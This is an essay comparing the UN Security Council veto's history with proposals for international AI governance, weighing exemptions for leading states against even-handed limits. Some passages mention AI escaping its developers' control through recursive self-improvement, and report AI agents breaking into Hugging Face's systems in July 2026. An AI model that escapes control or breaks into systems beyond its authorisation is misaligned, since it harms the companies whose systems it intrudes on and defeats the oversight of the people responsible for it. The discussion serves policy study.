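Defenders of the veto argue that without it the strongest states would have stayed out, and the UN would have failed as the League had. The American evidence for this is good. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator on the delegation, was "thrilled" that the veto was so conservative from a nationalist standpoint. In July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Lodge's grandson, by then a senator, said that his grandfather would have approved of it. Soviet refusals over the previous year also support the argument. James quotes the journalist James Reston's remark that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition".

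The evidence for the other three permanent members is much thinner. Britain and China had reportedly been willing to accept a duty to abstain in their own disputes. France signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, but changed its mind after Stettinius courted it. Britain wanted France in the Council as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe, and the United States wanted China there as a counterweight in Asia. The French and Chinese vetoes therefore look more like favours from allies than concessions that either state won by threatening to stay away. James concludes that the UN could not have existed with fewer than three of its five vetoes.

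Another defence of the veto is that it keeps the Council from ordering a war against a great power. If a majority could vote for sanctions or force against the Soviet Union, either the vote would lead to a general war, or states would ignore it and the Council would lose its authority. Pérez Gil argues that the veto has prevented such a war for eighty-one years, and that removing it would open the way to the next great confrontation.

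It's hard to know how much of that record to credit to the veto. Pérez Gil himself says that nuclear weapons inhibit war between great powers, and all five permanent members have them. The veto can stop the Council from authorising a war, but it does not stop a great power from starting one. The danger that small states would vote a great power's soldiers into battle also turned out to be remote. Under the Charter, members were to place forces at the Council's disposal through special agreements, but no state ever concluded one. The Council has instead authorised willing states to fight.

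The Korean case gives the safety argument some support. The Soviet delegate was absent when the Council backed a war in which American troops later fought Chinese ones. A Soviet veto would have denied the war the UN's authority, though the United States might well have fought anyway.

Even if some privilege was necessary, it may not have had to be this one. James's main contribution is to show how many other formulas were under consideration.

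| Formula | Who raised it | What it would have changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters vote on disputes and force | US planners, as one option, 1943 | No single state could block a decision | Dropped |
| No vote for a party to a dispute | United States, Britain and China, 1944 | No permanent member could veto action against itself | Survived only for peaceful settlement |
| Three vetoes needed to defeat a proposal | Evatt, 1945 | A lone permanent member could not block | Rejected |
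| Regional body takes over after a veto | Evatt, 1945 | A veto would move the decision elsewhere | Rejected |
| Veto over discussion | Soviet Union, 1945 | One state could keep a dispute off the table | Withdrawn |

Not every great power would necessarily have accepted a formula that someone proposed. Under Evatt's three-veto rule, no veto since 1989 would have blocked a draft, assuming states had voted the same way, because France and Britain have cast none in that time and China, Russia and the United States have not all vetoed the same draft. The joint American, British and French vetoes over South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s would still have stood. The rule would have suited a state with two reliable allies among the five permanent members. The Soviet Union had none in 1945, so the rule would have been almost useless to it, as would the three-quarters vote.

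A Western state could probably have accepted a right to block only as part of a group, as James suggests of the United States, but a state that expected to be alone needed its own veto. James also concludes that security organisations whose members have very unequal power have no easy alternative to some form of veto.

His evidence against this veto is stronger where it concerns the veto's scope. Stalin gave up the veto over discussion in a single conversation, even though Molotov had held up the conference over it. This shows that great powers ask for more than they need, and that others can find out how much more only by refusing. Nobody pressed the Soviet Union as hard on the veto over nominating a Secretary-General or admitting new members. The United States did try in 1946 to keep the veto from applying to the control of atomic energy.

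### What the veto bought and what it cost

No permanent member has ever left the UN, whereas Japan and Germany both left the League. The veto can't be the whole explanation, because both countries had vetoes in the League. A permanent member also gives up little by staying in the UN when the Council can't act against it. The veto clearly gave the Soviet Union a reason to come back in 1950, after it had seen what the Council could do in its absence.

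*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on the companion website to Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws's handbook of Council procedure, gives these totals up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | Since 1990 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
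| All | 232 | 88 | 320 |

Russia and China each cast one more veto in September 2026, and Russia cast another in October, bringing the total to at least 323. The raw totals need careful reading because fifty-one of the Soviet vetoes blocked applications for UN membership, mostly in the early years, when the Soviet Union feared being outvoted in the Assembly. Two permanent members can also veto the same draft, so there are fewer blocked proposals than vetoes.

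The United States cast no veto until March 1970, when decolonisation had changed the UN's membership and Washington could no longer count on a friendly majority. Since then it has cast more vetoes than any other member, most often to block decisions it thinks would harm Israel. This fits James's account of 1945, in which states value the veto most when they expect to lose the vote, and it suggests that the early Soviet lead in vetoes was not simply a sign of greater obstructiveness.

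Vetoes fell to their lowest point in the 1990s and have since risen. Security Council Report counts 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014, and 47 on 37 drafts in the next ten. Fourteen of those 37 drafts concerned the civil war in Syria. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'* calls this the sixth such American veto since October 2023.

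A veto can also end a regime's monitoring while its rules remain in force. In March 2024 Russia ended 14 years of UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea by vetoing the renewal of the expert panel responsible for it. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel on Iran, against 11 votes in favour (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions themselves remained binding, but Russia and China maintain that they lapsed in 2025. Because such panels need regular renewal, each permanent member can end them whenever they come up for a vote, even if it originally voted to set them up.

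Peacekeeping missions have the same weakness. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have replaced the 35-year-old UN mission in Western Sahara the following spring. The Council then rejected a Russian draft to extend the mission for a year. Only three members supported it, so the United States did not need to use its veto. The mandate expired the next day. The elected members can also block a proposal if seven of them withhold their votes.

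The tally also leaves out drafts that never came to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to veto them. Diplomats call this the pocket veto, and Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where such threats, open or implied, prevented meaningful action. There is almost no written record of these threats, so the number of vetoes understates the veto's effect by an unknown amount.

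Still, the Council has acted on some issues that divide its permanent members. It imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, although Britain and the United States vetoed other resolutions on both. Russia argues that the veto forces states to compromise, and there is some evidence for this. In July 2022 the Council renewed its scheme for sending aid into Syria shortly after Russia had vetoed an earlier text. The argument is weaker when the permanent member is itself at war, since it may have little interest in compromise.

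### Working around the veto

The Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, which the United States sponsored, lets the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, recommend collective measures, including force, when disagreement among the permanent members blocks the Council. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly by a procedural vote, so nobody can veto the referral. It has done so eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, the first such referral since 1982. The Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times.

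However, the Assembly can only make recommendations. It has recommended military assistance under this procedure once, for Korea in 1951, and scholars dispute whether it was only endorsing what the Council had already decided. Its recommendations work best when willing states can carry them out without the others. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later.

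Since April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and France, Britain and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. Vetoing states do not have to explain themselves, but all of them had done so up to the end of 2025. The Assembly had already used the procedure 15 times when it met on 10 November 2026 to discuss the Western Sahara veto, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*.

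The debate cannot overturn a veto, and it has had no obvious deterrent effect. In 2024, two years after the rule began, vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, though there might have been more without the rule. A voluntary pledge by France and Mexico to restrain use of the veto in cases of mass atrocity has the support of 107 states. France is the only permanent member among them, and it last cast a veto in 1989.

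## The argument for exempting the leading states from AI limits

The Security Council veto protects its holders from enforcement, but the Charter's rules still apply to them. Some proposals for AI would give the leading states a greater privilege, because other states would accept limits on advanced AI while the leaders remained free to develop it.

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) give the fullest statement of this idea in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They are concerned with AI powerful enough to change the balance of power between states. They expect professional norms and national laws to restrain companies to some extent, but not governments that compete for military advantage. They therefore turn to agreements between states. The one they think most feasible, which they call NPT+, is modeled on the NPT.

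### The three parts of NPT+

In an NPT+ regime, a small club of major powers would keep advanced AI and stop it from spreading to anyone else. The members would agree on norms for its use and compensate the states they shut out, much as the NPT promises non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear power. The compensation could include remote access to AI, so that a hospital in an excluded country could query a model that stayed on its owner's computers.

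The norms limit what members do with their AI systems, not how powerful a system they may build. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that members might need to tell each other little more than their military doctrines.

The club could restrict the technology through one state's export controls, informal coordination or a treaty. The United States already restricts advanced chips largely on its own, through export controls that work because chip companies elsewhere depend on American design software. Through the informal Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their exports of weapons and related goods. The NPT is a treaty, so the excluded states themselves have agreed to it. Export controls don't need the consent of the states they exclude, but they stop working once those states find another supplier. Emery‑Xu and colleagues were unsure how long the American hold on chip design would last.

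### Why leaders would prefer it to equal limits

The main alternative is verified limits on every state, including the leaders, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a system. Other states or an international agency would check compliance. Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that this would address more of the risks, but they think NPT+ would be easier to set up and run.

Proponents of exempting the leading states rely partly on the realist argument that if the United States or China had a large lead, it would be hard to offer it enough to give that lead up. NPT+ protects the lead instead. Proponents also find no clear precedent in arms treaties for great powers accepting verified limits on developing a weapon they could not replace with another.

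NPT+ would need less intrusive inspection too. Governments can track chips as they cross borders, but to check a cap, inspectors must see what a state is doing inside its own data centres. States are likely to resist this more for AI than for most weapons, because AI is closely tied to hacking. Unlike explosives, which an inspector can count without weakening them, a hacking tool loses most of its value once a rival knows about it.

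Cheating would also do less damage if the leaders were exempt. As Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out, the balance of power shifts much less when a tenth country gets the bomb than when the first one does. A follower that secretly trained a forbidden system would probably only catch up with systems the leaders already had. If a leader cheated on a cap that held both leaders back, it might gain a lead that its rival could never close. Under such a cap, inspectors would therefore have to detect a breach early enough for other states to stop it. Each leader would also want to know in advance that it would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed.

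Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that caps could make a race worse. If caps keep every state near the same level, many may end up just short of a breakthrough and have a strong reason to cheat or skip safety work. Without caps, the leaders might draw so far ahead that nobody else would think it worth competing. This argument is plausible when there is one leader, but much weaker when two leaders stay evenly matched, as the United States and China easily could in a club that included both.

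All this makes a fairly good case that leaders would accept NPT+ more readily than equal limits, but it offers much less evidence about whether NPT+ would prevent disasters. Even on feasibility, the paper is not quite consistent. The abstract says it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible, while the conclusion says NPT+ is.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a narrower kind of nonproliferation that would keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They justify the unequal treatment by arguing that threats can deter a major power, which has a great deal to lose, whereas rogue actors are less predictable, so other states have to limit their capabilities.

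The plan has three parts:

1. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips and keep track of where each chip is. Software on the chip could check its location and shut it down if someone moved it to an unauthorised country.
2. Companies would guard their model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards.
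3. Companies would also check who their customers are and train their models to refuse help with weapons.

They suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches expert virologists.

The security they ask for fits that choice of target. They want companies to protect weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle, but not against the most capable states. They argue that protecting weights against those states could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They hope that China will guard its own chips, for the same reason that the United States wants Russia to guard its enriched uranium.

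China has less reason to help run this plan's controls because it is also one of their targets. The plan's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a licence and illegally sends them on to China.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others through AI, first by secretly interfering with its training runs and, if that fails, with open cyberattacks and perhaps missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The leaders would escape legal limits on development but would still be constrained by each other's threats. Weaker states would have to rely on the leaders to restrain one another.

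*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a milder proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024). Participating states would regulate advanced AI development at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. This scheme favours members over non-members. Leading states that joined would have to accept some regulation of their own companies, although they would write it themselves.

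### What could go wrong with NPT+

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect their own proposal to divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", which they think is probably unavoidable if only some nations may hold the technology. They would soften the division by guaranteeing the excluded states a share of the economic benefits, and perhaps protection as well. But this compensation works only if a country can enjoy the benefits without holding the technology or its most dangerous inputs. They think a regime that restricts chips would be difficult or impossible to build if the chips that a modern economy runs on are also good enough to train advanced AI.

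Another weakness is that the club has to enforce its own rules. Major powers have reasons to supply friendly states with security technology and to overlook those states' violations. The major powers' companies also want to sell to the excluded countries. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western committee that had controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. So if NPT+ prevented disasters, governments might lose interest in maintaining it.

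A leaky regime could even do harm. An excluded state that still got some computing power and felt threatened might skip safety work to make up for its disadvantage. The club would then have fewer rivals, but some would be more reckless.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The United States could not expect China to help enforce a rule that exempted only the United States. NPT+ therefore has to exempt every state that could wreck it, but each additional exemption leaves another state free to cause the harm the regime is meant to prevent.

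### Why the leaders' own risk has to fall

The most important condition Emery‑Xu and colleagues attach to NPT+ is that members' incentive to take risks must fall as the technology matures. They think this happened with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could survive a first strike and still retaliate, an extra warhead added little, and both could agree to reduce their deployed arsenals. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learn to make one class of systems reliably do what they intend. States might then see little point in building riskier systems for a modest gain. If each new advance remained as tempting as the last, members would keep taking risks, and NPT+ would not be enough.

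Suppose, for illustration, that ten states develop advanced AI. Two leaders each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and eight followers each have a 1% chance. If these risks are independent, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98² × 0.99⁸, or about 11.4%. NPT+ would stop the followers but not the leaders, which would cut the yearly risk to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%.

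That is a large reduction. Stopping only the two leaders would achieve less, leaving a yearly risk of 7.7%. But even a 4% yearly risk adds up to about 33% over ten years. The table compares this with two other cases. In all three, each follower's risk stays at 1% a year unless the regime stops that state.

| Each leader's yearly risk | Ten-year risk without the regime | Ten-year risk with the followers stopped |
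|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 70% | 33% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every year | 59% | 8% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by one point a year | 88% | 74% |

NPT+ removes most of the danger if the leaders' risk falls quickly. If their risk keeps rising, the regime still helps, but the world would probably suffer a catastrophe within the decade anyway. Supporters of NPT+ therefore need a reason to expect the leaders' risk to fall, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues say only that it may.

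### When the danger comes from the leaders

The result also depends on the followers together causing more of the risk than the leaders do. That may be true of terrorism, where the danger grows with the number of places from which someone could steal or misuse a system, but it is probably not true of accidents at the frontier of the technology. Suppose each leader had a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and each follower only 0.1%. The total yearly risk would be about 10.5%, close to the 11.4% of the original example, but stopping all eight followers would reduce it only to about 9.8%.

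Even proponents of nonproliferation give reasons to take this second picture seriously. Emery‑Xu and colleagues write that many of AI's most severe dangers arise from development itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think a state that ran one at full speed with present safeguards would very likely lose control of the result, and they worry that officials might accept a chance of disaster above 10% rather than fall behind a rival. Only states or companies near the frontier could start a recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence rather than nonproliferation to stop them.

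OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was nothing like a catastrophe, but controls on what other countries may build would not have prevented it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the leading states would gain from limits on themselves. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Those people assume that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, the race would be disastrous for the states in it.

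A rival that expected a state's AI project to neutralize its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, the system could escape control, and a system able to overpower any army would threaten its owner too. The risk of escape would be high, because progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to make the system safe. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

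They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but only this order fits their description.)

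If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine. Verification could be far from perfect and still produce that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman also think verification would be feasible, because the enormous data centres such a project needs are visible from space. They admit that it would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

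If Katzke and Futerman are right that the leading states face a trust dilemma, a limit that binds both leaders is better for each of them than racing. Neither would be making a sacrifice by accepting it, which weakens the realist claim that leaders will want a privilege in return. Katzke and Futerman also think that only the United States and its allies, and perhaps China, have the resources to build superintelligence, so the limit would mainly constrain the states that NPT+ exempts.

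### The realist reply

A realist can accept that the leaders would be better off if both held back and still doubt that they will. The 11% threshold depends on invented payoffs, and the most doubtful is the 0 for a state that holds back while its rival builds. If states care above all about survival, being at a rival's mercy should be far worse than 0. With a payoff of −20 instead, and the others unchanged, holding back is the better choice only if the state is more than about 72% sure that its rival is doing the same.

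Katzke and Futerman describe a similar problem themselves. In their example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares about survival would then build, even though doing so endangers all of humanity. Verification could change its decision by lowering the chance that China builds to below 10%, so the disagreement is largely about how good verification can be.

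Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a pause is unlikely to work because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would carry on for fear of the other's secret work. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that a single breach might give the cheater so much power that nobody could retaliate. This is a problem for Keohane's account of how regimes last without a hegemon, which relies on the threat of losing future cooperation, because there may be no future cooperation to lose if one breach can settle the contest.

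Realists can also argue that exempting the leading states might lead to limits on them later. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT supported the treaties that cut American and Russian arsenals, because without it the two countries might have wanted more warheads to face more nuclear-armed states. NPT+ could similarly reduce the number of rivals that each leader has to watch. I find this the most persuasive defence of an exemption, but it depends on the leaders wanting to limit themselves once they are secure, and NPT+ sets no deadline for them to do so.

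Waiting could also make equal limits harder to get. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that a state unsure whether it will win a race has reason to support limits that protect the loser. As it becomes more confident of winning, it will prefer rules that only keep others out. A leader that would have accepted an equal cap early on may therefore insist on an exemption later.

Realists might still prefer an exemption that states would adopt over an equal limit that they would never agree on. The strength of this argument depends on the leaders' own risk. Suppose an equal limit would cut the whole world's risk to 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years, and that a failed attempt to negotiate one would leave no regime. If the leaders' risk stays constant, as in the first row of the table, governments should try for the equal limit only if they think it has at least a 57% chance of success. If the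 leaders' risk halves every year, they would need to be about 95% sure of success, so the exemption is almost always the better choice. If it rises by a percentage point a year, a 17% chance is enough. All three thresholds are too high if governments could still adopt an exemption after failing to agree on an equal limit, because they would then lose only the time the attempt took.

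## The argument that durable AI limits need even-handed rules

The ten-year risks calculated for NPT+ assume that the excluded states comply for the whole decade, which critics of great-power privilege doubt. They argue that the leading states would need more and more force or payment to maintain an unequal rule, whereas states would mostly follow an even-handed rule voluntarily. This argument comes largely from writers on trade, the United Nations and postwar settlements, though some authors now apply parts of it to AI.

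### Why states follow rules

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd gives three reasons a state might follow an international rule. It may fear punishment, expect to gain, or regard the rule as legitimate and believe it ought to obey. Compliance looks the same from outside in all three cases, but Hurd argues that it differs in the resources it requires and in how long it lasts.

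A state that complies out of fear will cheat when nobody is looking, so whoever enforces the rule must spend heavily on surveillance. Threats also breed resentment, and each one makes a state less likely to comply without a threat next time. A state that complies for gain needs less watching, but it keeps reassessing the deal and will leave as soon as it finds better terms. A state that regards the rule as legitimate sees following it as part of its own interests, so it complies by habit. Hurd thinks legitimacy takes more resources to establish than coercion but fewer in the long run.

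Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, likewise argue that support with a moral basis may be steadier than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats stop being credible. Keohane had earlier explained how self-interest could sustain a regime after its hegemon declined, so moral support is a further reason regimes might last.

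Hurd treats legitimacy as a belief, so states can regard an unfair rule as legitimate. He also thinks that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, which is roughly what a defender of privilege would hope for. Anyone arguing for even-handed rules therefore has to show that states do not regard rules that favour the strong as legitimate.

### When unequal treatment is unfair

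*Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, by the international lawyer Franck, comes closest to showing that rules must be even-handed to last. Franck argued that the more legitimate a rule appears, the more strongly it pulls states towards compliance. Clarity strengthens this pull, since a state can easily reinterpret a vague rule to suit itself. So does coherence, which means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules.

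Franck's example of incoherence is a debt-relief scheme that forgives the loans of countries whose names begin with A to M. It would help some poor countries, but it would seem arbitrary because nobody allocates benefits by the alphabet. But coherence doesn't require identical treatment. Franck accepts the trade preferences for poor countries that Krasner discussed, because a widely shared principle explains why those countries get different terms.

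An AI rule can be even-handed and still fall mainly on two states. A cap on computing power that applied to everyone would at first constrain little outside the United States and China. A rule that exempted whoever had passed the cap by a certain date, as the NPT does for nuclear tests, is closer to an arbitrary distinction. Its defenders could reply that the date reflects a real difference, since nobody can make a state unlearn a technology. But if governments knew the date in advance, they would have a strong reason to pass the cap before then.

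Buchanan and Keohane set a standard less demanding than equality. They argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and progress towards it needs working institutions. But they require that outsiders can challenge an institution's terms and that the institution can revise them. An AI exemption with a fixed review date might pass that test, while a permanent one probably would not.

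### Why a leading state might bind itself

Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a leading state has a selfish reason to accept limits. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order. To build a lasting order, it must convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor desert them, which it does by joining institutions that restrict its own freedom. In exchange, the others commit themselves to arrangements that suit the leader and may outlast its lead. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's formula that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions," so a state that loses an argument within one knows it has not lost everything.

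His strongest example is the settlement after 1945, when the United States created NATO and the postwar economic institutions at the height of its power. Relations among the industrial democracies stayed stable after the Soviet threat ended.

Ikenberry expects a leading state to be best placed to make this bargain when its lead is largest, because it then has the most restraint to offer. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect the opposite in AI, where a state that grows confident of winning will prefer rules that only keep others out. The difference probably depends on whether the leader expects its lead to last. American officials in 1945 could assume that other countries would recover. A government that thought advanced AI would make its lead permanent would see no need to protect itself against later weakness.

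The bargain also depends on what kind of states make it. Ikenberry argues that a proposed security guarantee failed in 1815 mainly because undemocratic states could not make binding commitments. This was clearest in Russia, where foreign policy followed the tsar's personal ideas. Democracies can commit more credibly, partly because foreigners can see how they reach decisions. Of the two leading AI states, only the United States is a democracy, so an agreement between them may resemble the 1815 settlement more than the 1945 one.

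Realists dispute even the postwar case. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted that binding institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. William Wohlforth argued, more simply, that no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War because American power was too great for one to work. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. The postwar settlement, which also included the veto, shows at most that a leading state can gain by accepting some restraint while keeping considerable privileges.

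### The cost of unwilling compliance

Hurd's point about cost matters most for rules that need active help. He quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who thought legitimacy was most useful for work that takes enthusiasm, loyalty and careful judgment. An AI limit would involve some work like this, because officials would have to notice suspicious chip purchases, question their own companies and report embarrassing accidents. A resentful government could do all of this slowly and badly without breaking any rule.

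Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding that applies a similar point to AI, drawing lessons from American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same risk would arise in cooperation on AI safety.

Realists can answer that the leading states need little help if they control something everyone else needs, such as advanced chips. The problems Hurd describes apply mainly to rules that weaker states must carry out themselves, and much less to a rule that works by withholding something they need. But once other countries make such chips, the leading states also need those countries' governments to cooperate willingly.

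### Excluded states and their alternatives

States that dislike a regime can also look for another one. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, makes this argument about AI. It warns that the dialogue Washington and Beijing set up in September 2026 could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It also argues that competition between the two for markets may limit collusion and gives countries such as India leverage.

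India, for example, has kept its options open. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, but has not joined WAICO, the China-led AI cooperation organisation. It also did not join a declaration in which 20 other countries asked for common rules on advanced AI.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and tested its own bomb in 1949. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that it rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

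The main realist reply is that resentment changes little when a government has no alternative. A government with no other source of chips or AI models can complain about the rules, but it will probably follow them. Buchanan and Keohane concede much of this. They say a weak democracy's participation in a body such as the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because staying out would harm it so much. They also think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside institutions than outside them. Joining an unfair AI regime might therefore still be most countries' best option.

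The Soviet example doesn't refute this reply, because the Soviet Union could build its own bomb and most countries could not. But the reply assumes that the leading states act together. While the United States and China compete for customers, a third country that rejects one's terms can turn to the other. If the two cooperated closely enough to prevent this, they would already have much of the trust they need to limit each other.

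### Exemptions as precedents

If a regime must treat like cases alike, any state that comes to resemble an exempt one can ask for the same terms. Under NPT+, the exempt states would be those that lead in AI, and the leaders can change within a few years. A country that trained a comparable system after the treaty took effect could fairly ask why its rivals should stay exempt just because they built theirs first. According to The Tribune, India, which never joined the NPT, already argues that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capabilities.

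Exemptions can also spread to a strong state's friends. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone on the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. In the 1990s, the Fund repeatedly relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons, giving them much of the benefit of a formal privilege they didn't have. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect something similar from members of an AI club.

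A realist would say that a precedent matters only if the next country to claim the same privilege can harm those who refuse it. The Security Council's history supports this view, since several large countries have campaigned for permanent seats for decades and none has gained one. But the five permanent members can block any amendment that would admit another, and an AI club would have no such veto over a country learning to build advanced AI. It would have to keep newcomers out by controlling what they can buy, so it could refuse them only as long as those controls worked.

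### Rule-makers who break their own rules

Hurd's *After Anarchy* explains why even the strongest states care about the Security Council's legitimacy. States that regard an organisation as legitimate defer to it, associate themselves with it and invoke its symbols, so even a state that could act without its approval has reason to seek that approval. In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution to clear the way for war in Iraq and spent weeks looking for votes, which strongly suggests that they valued the Council's approval. According to Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series Part IV*, Hurd has also said that unfairness can wear away the Council's legitimacy and so its power.

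Franck has an even better example of a strong state's restraint. The United States had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except in domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. When Nicaragua sued in the 1980s over the mining of its harbours, the United States could have ended the case by declaring the mining a domestic matter. Its lawyers instead chose defences that left the decision to the Court, which rejected them all. Franck thinks no lawyer wanted to make such an absurd claim to the judges.

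A leading state might forbid others to build AI systems that its own companies build carelessly. The declaration that India did not sign cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. After such an incident, a government that had exempted its own developers would find it hard to lecture others about safety. The Tribune makes a related complaint about China, which it thinks is content to talk about responsible governance while conceding nothing on capability.

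The same cases also support the realists. The three governments withdrew their Iraq resolution when they could not find the votes, and the invasion went ahead without it. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) assesses his own theory against later events, including the Iraq War. The United States lost the Nicaragua case and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. In both cases, a strong state sought legitimacy but did not change course when it was refused.

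This is probably the weakest of the four objections to privilege, because an exempt state has no rule to break. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution loses legitimacy when its conduct departs badly from its declared procedures and goals. By that standard, a treaty that openly exempts the leading states could be more legitimate than an equal treaty that nobody enforces against them. The objection therefore works best against treaties that are equal only on paper, and an advocate of even-handed rules has to show that the leading states would obey them.

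### Joining and refusing in numbers

To see where the two sides disagree, suppose that one strong state and ten weak ones are considering an AI limit, and that each state's position without an agreement counts as zero.

The strong state would gain 30 from the safer world created by a limit that also bound it, but it would lose 50 by giving up its own development, so it refuses. If it is exempt, it gains 20 and loses nothing.

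Each weak state loses 3 by complying. If the limit binds the strong state, each weak state gains 5, for a net gain of 2. If the strong state is exempt, much of the danger remains, so each weak state gains only 2 and ends up 1 behind. It then refuses unless somebody pays it. Paying each weak state 1.5 costs the strong state 15 in total and leaves everyone ahead.

Now suppose the strong state has a rival and values a limit on both of them at 60 rather than 30. An equal limit then leaves it 10 better off, so it joins without any privilege, provided its rival also finds the deal worthwhile.

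| Arrangement | Strong state | Each weak state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limit, worth 30 to the strong state | −20 | +2 | Strong state refuses |
| Exemption, no payment | +20 | −1 | Weak states refuse |
| Exemption, payment of 1.5 each | +5 | +0.5 | All join |
| Equal limit, worth 60 to the strong state | +10 | +2 | All join |

With these numbers, the strong state does better by accepting the equal limit than by compensating the others for agreeing to its exemption. This is a simple version of Ikenberry's argument. The realist's case depends on the first row, where the equal limit is worth only 30.

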